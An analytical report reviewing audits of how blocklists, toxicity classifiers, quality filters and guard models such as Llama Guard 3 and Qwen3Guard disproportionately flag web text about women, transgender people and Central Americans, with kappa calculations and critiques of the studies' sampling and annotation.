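Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl. A program found people's names, matched them to Wikipedia titles, and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata. The average sample had 128,025 mentions. Two-thirds were of Western men and 4 percent were of "post-colonial" women, a category that includes women from minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

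The two lists were the Shutterstock list and the reduced version of Hatebase, and a single match flagged a sentence. The three toxicity classifiers were Perspective, profanity-check and the FastText classifier that Dolma's developers used. The team also trained two quality filters, which keep documents that resemble either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. The last column, calculated from these figures, is the removal rate for Western women divided by the rate for Western men.

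| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 1.8 |
| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.3 |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 1.2 |
| FastText | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 3.0 |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 4.2 |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 0.8 |
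| Quality, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 0.7 |

The classifiers removed much less than the Shutterstock list, but two of them were proportionally more skewed. Profanity-check was over four times as likely to remove a mention of a Western woman as one of a Western man, while the list was nearly twice as likely. The list still removed more mentions of Western women overall. In an average sample it removed about 930, which was about 420 more than it would have removed at the men's rate. For profanity-check, the excess was about 150.

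The Shutterstock list and profanity-check did little to change women's share of all mentions, which was 21.5 percent before filtering, 21.2 percent after the Shutterstock list and 21.4 percent after profanity-check. The OpenWebText quality filter raised it to 24.7 percent because it removed so many mentions of men.

Stranisci and Hardmeier write that the lists and classifiers always affected women most, but their table shows exceptions. Hatebase removed post-colonial men slightly more often than Western women, and Perspective treated the four groups almost alike.

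Part of the gap comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the lists and classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the top five before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily harmful. Other matches were accidental. The Shutterstock list's most frequent match was "dick", and because the study covered named people, the list probably removed some harmless sentences about men called Dick. One of Hatebase's five most frequent matches was "married to", which is common in ordinary biographies.

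The audit measured how much the filters removed but did not check how many of the removed sentences should have been kept. It also covers only people well known enough to be in the database, so it gives little evidence about how the filters treat text about private individuals. The database has more men than women and more Westerners than others.

### How little the filters overlap

Two filters that remove similar amounts of text may remove different sentences. Profanity-check flagged 2,155 sentences and FastText flagged 2,649, but they had only about 950 in common, a quarter of the sentences flagged by either. Perspective flagged only 459, partly because the team set a high threshold of 0.8, and profanity-check also flagged 90 percent of those. Among the word lists, Shutterstock's mostly matched sexual words, while Hatebase's top matches included "slave", "blacks" and "dykes".

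The quality filters could not replace any of these tools, because both increased the share of the corpus made up of flagged sentences. The Wikipedia version kept 85 percent of all sentences and 90.5 percent of those that a list or toxicity classifier had flagged (93.5 percent in one passage of the paper). The OpenWebText version kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69.3 percent of the flagged ones. If 3 percent of sentences were flagged before filtering, the OpenWebText filter would raise that to 3.8 percent. This result fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that quality filters made models more toxic.

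### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Stranisci and colleagues used 102,727 documents from the same crawl as the earlier audit. They looked for sentences that named people whose gender and country of birth they could find, or that contained words for genders and nationalities. Their filters were the two lists and two classifiers, Dolma's FastText classifier and HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guard models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which is built on a model from the French company Mistral.

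Simple agreement is a poor way to compare such tools. If each flags 5 percent of sentences at random, they will agree on about 90 percent of them, because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of sentences on which two tools agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags a sentence. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

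Suppose a list flags 200 of 1,000 sentences, a guard model flags 150, and they have 100 in common. Both pass 750 sentences, so they agree on 850, or 85 percent. By chance they would agree on 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 71 percent, so

κ = (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

Kappa also depends on how common the flags are. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa is 0.18 if 52 of those agreements are "yes" and one is "no", but 0.77 if they are split almost evenly.

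### Guard models and the Shutterstock list

The table gives kappa for the Shutterstock list and the three guard models.

| | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| MD-Judge | 0.34 | – | 0.60 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more with a list of obscenities than with Llama Guard, a guard model of similar size. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the guard models' decisions are strongly associated with the presence of blocklisted words.

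The team found only weak agreement between the guard models and the other three filters. This result is less informative for HateBERT, which flagged about 0.1 percent of the sentences in the team's comparison of men and women. Its kappa with a guard model that flags a fifth of sentences could not exceed about 0.01, even if the guard model flagged every sentence that HateBERT did. Dolma's classifier flagged over a fifth of the same sentences, so its weak agreement with the guard models is better evidence that they detect different things.

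Agreement with a list does not show that a guard model works like one. In the worked example, kappa is 0.48, close to the real figure for Qwen3Guard, yet the guard model passes half of the sentences that contain a listed word, and a third of the sentences it flags contain no listed word. Two tools can also agree because they target the same content. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) includes sexual "references" in the guard model's category for sexual content, so a model that applied this policy perfectly would flag many of the sentences that the Shutterstock list flags.

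Alibaba's Qwen team tried to stop the model from relying on single words. The team used keywords such as "TNT" to generate unsafe prompts, and paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar wording. Its example pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", which teaches the model that "make" is harmless. But "bomb" appears only in the unsafe prompt, so this pair would also teach the model to associate "bomb" with unsafe prompts. A safe question about how police dispose of a bomb would have taught it more about context.

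A better test of word matching uses harmless text that contains suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on harmless prompts with words typical of prompt injection, an attack in which text given to a model tries to override its instructions. Of the harmless prompts with three such words, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 3.5 percent and Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.9 percent. A list of those words would have flagged them all, so these guard models do more than match words, at least for this type of attack.

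Other results are less favourable. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces a different guard model and traces many of the model's false alarms to words such as "charge" and "punish" in harmless prompts, though some of the test's "safe" labels were debatable. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech.

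The guard model WildGuard did even worse on posts containing slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* tested it on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. WildGuard flagged every post in which people from the targeted community considered the slur reclaimed, along with nearly all the derogatory posts, so on this collection it behaved almost exactly like a three-word blocklist. Its developers designed it for conversations with chatbots rather than social media posts. Across all the systems in the study, agreement with the community's majority judgement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the racial slur, where nearly every system did worse than chance.

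### Who the tools flag

Stranisci and colleagues then compared how often each tool flagged sentences about different groups. The table gives some of their results.

| Tool | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
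| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guard models flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. Hatebase flagged them less often, which the team attributes to the list's lack of slurs for transgender people. The Shutterstock list and every guard model also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men, though the gap was smaller. However, Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people slightly less often than mentions of men.

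These rates are far higher than the 2 to 4 percent that the Shutterstock list removed in the earlier audit because the team didn't use a general sample of sentences. According to the paper, it calculated the rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The 76.8 percent is therefore a share of flagged sentences, and doesn't mean that the list would remove three-quarters of all web sentences about transgender people.

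Choosing sentences this way can create a gap between groups that the list treats equally. Suppose the list flags 200 of 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 200 of 10,000 about cisgender people. The other filters flag another 60 sentences about transgender people and another 200 about cisgender people. The list then accounts for 200 of the 260 flagged sentences (77 percent) for the transgender group and 200 of 400 (50 percent) for the cisgender group. These shares are close to the published figures, even though the list flagged 2 percent of each group in this example.

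The same effect could explain part of the Hatebase result. When the Shutterstock list brings more transgender sentences into the collection, the share of them that Hatebase flags falls, whatever slurs Hatebase contains. The guard models' gaps may also come partly from how the sentences were selected, because the models tend to flag sentences with words on the Shutterstock list, and the transgender sentences in the collection contained such words more often. Comparing transgender and cisgender sentences separately among those with a listed word and those without one would show how much of the gap remains.

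The published rates also don't quite fit the description of the sample. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, their rates would add up to at least 100 percent for each group. For cisgender mentions they add up to only 77 percent, so at least 23 percent of those sentences triggered none of the filters at the settings used for the table. The paper's totals don't match either. The flagged and unflagged sentences add up to 329,869, but the paper gives 308,308 for the combined set.

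The result for women is better supported than the one for transgender people, because Stranisci and Hardmeier found a gap in the same direction without first selecting flagged sentences. Their audit had no separate figures for transgender people.

### The Central American figures

The most extreme figures are for Central America, where Llama Guard flagged 95.9 percent of mentions, compared with 26.2 percent for other regions. The paper's appendix doesn't give group sizes, but only certain sizes can produce the published percentages after rounding. For Central America, Hatebase's 0.2 percent and HateBERT's 0.4 percent together require at least 445 sentences, so the group wasn't tiny. Some other groups may have been much smaller, since the rates for gender-nonconforming people and Eastern Europe would fit groups of just 55 and 63 sentences.

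Several hundred sentences may still be too few if they come from only a few pages. It would be surprising if 99.3 percent of sentences from varied writing about Central America contained an obscenity, but a handful of pornographic pages that repeat a nationality in every line could produce that figure. The team allowed for sentences from the same document when it calculated the margins of error for kappa, but its method for flag rates treats every sentence as independent. The margins on the Central America flag rates are therefore probably too narrow. Counting the documents and websites behind these sentences would show whether the tools are flagging mentions of the region or one kind of page.

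### Harms that no filter caught

The guard models also checked 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, taken from the same documents. Each guard model classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them (1.5 to 4.2 percent) as unsafe. Llama Guard put over two-thirds of the sentences it classified as unsafe under intellectual property or privacy. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent crime, political topics and sexual content.

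These gaps are unsurprising, because obscenity lists weren't designed to find private addresses or pirated software. MD-Judge's results are more relevant to the filters, because it assigned 2,948 of the sentences to "representation and toxicity", a category that includes the hate speech three of the filters target.

These counts are based on the guard models' labels, which can be wrong. For example, all three models flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreign voters, and one annotator objected that removing it would lose a political point of view. The labels for an advertisement for cannabis sweets are easier to defend. Llama Guard and MD-Judge labelled it unsafe, Qwen3Guard labelled it "controversial", and no filter flagged it. The audit counted "controversial" as unsafe, which raised Qwen3Guard's flag rates throughout.

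### What two annotators would keep

The audit claims that people would keep 88.5 percent of the text that filters flagged and 91.3 percent of the text that guard models flagged. It bases this on the judgments of two undergraduate linguistics students, a man and a woman interning with the team. They read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one, and could also describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause.

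The team oversampled sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed. This is sensible for studying disagreements, but it leaves fewer of the clear cases that every tool flags and most people would remove. The 88.5 percent figure is therefore probably higher than it would be for a random sample of flagged text. Asking about the harm of removal may also have made the students more reluctant to remove anything.

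The students agreed on 85 percent of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If they removed about the same number, each must have removed about 83 sentences, and both removed only about 46 of the same ones. On that estimate, 91 percent of the sample would be kept if removal required both votes, but only 76 percent if one vote was enough. The main figures therefore depend on how the team combined the two students' answers.

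The two annotators' reasons show why the decisions were difficult. They wanted to remove 41 sentences because these treated sex workers as commodities, but keep 22 because removing them would make sex workers less visible. One of the 22 advertised "call girls in Hyderabad". The most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information, such as how a doctor examines a wart. Stranisci and colleagues call the annotation a first pass and say that two people can't represent how judgements vary between cultures. The annotation shows that the tools flag a good deal of text that some careful readers would keep, but it doesn't measure what share of flagged web text that is.

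### Proposed remedies

Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish each list with figures for how often it flags text about different groups. Anyone with the list and a sample of web text could calculate these figures. But a higher rate for one group doesn't show that the list is unfair to it, because the flagged text about that group may include more pornography. Developers would also need people to read a sample of the flagged text about each group and count the harmless sentences. Equalizing the rates without this check could mean keeping pornography about women or deleting harmless text about men.

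Neither audit tested whether publishing such figures leads anyone to improve a filter. Dixon and colleagues' addition of harmless training examples comes closest to a measured remedy, but it works for classifiers and not for lists, whose owners can only change the entries or their weights. *EGS* (2026) describes such changes to a list of 350 terms meant for educational chatbots. Its developers found that "hate speech" and "having sex" scored as high-risk but also appeared in ordinary questions about civics and health, so they removed or down-weighted terms likely to cause false alarms. Developers could use the same check to find terms that mostly match harmless text about a particular group.

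Stranisci and Hardmeier suggest using filters to guide human curators instead of deleting text automatically. That would suit a small, carefully chosen corpus, but not one as large as C4.

Some guard models let users rewrite the policy in the prompt. *Policy Over Purpose* tested this with Google's ShieldGemma by adding a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed slurs rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but about 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that called every post reclaimed would have scored 0.74. The new wording lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which makes it more likely to miss real abuse. Adding definitions to the prompt helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 less accurate.

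Stranisci and colleagues also recommend consulting members of the affected groups. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) did so in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* for the 300 posts later used to test the guard models. They recruited Black, LGBTQ and female annotators through professional networks in AI and received 21 completed sets of judgements. Agreement was low within every group. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two people, was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the racial slur.

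In interviews, annotators connected their judgements to their own experiences with the words. The posts also often gave little sign of who was speaking or why. Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a group is not enough to make someone's labels a reliable standard. Developers can still learn about harmless uses that a list's compilers didn't know by consulting members of a group, but those members are likely to disagree about whether to keep a post.
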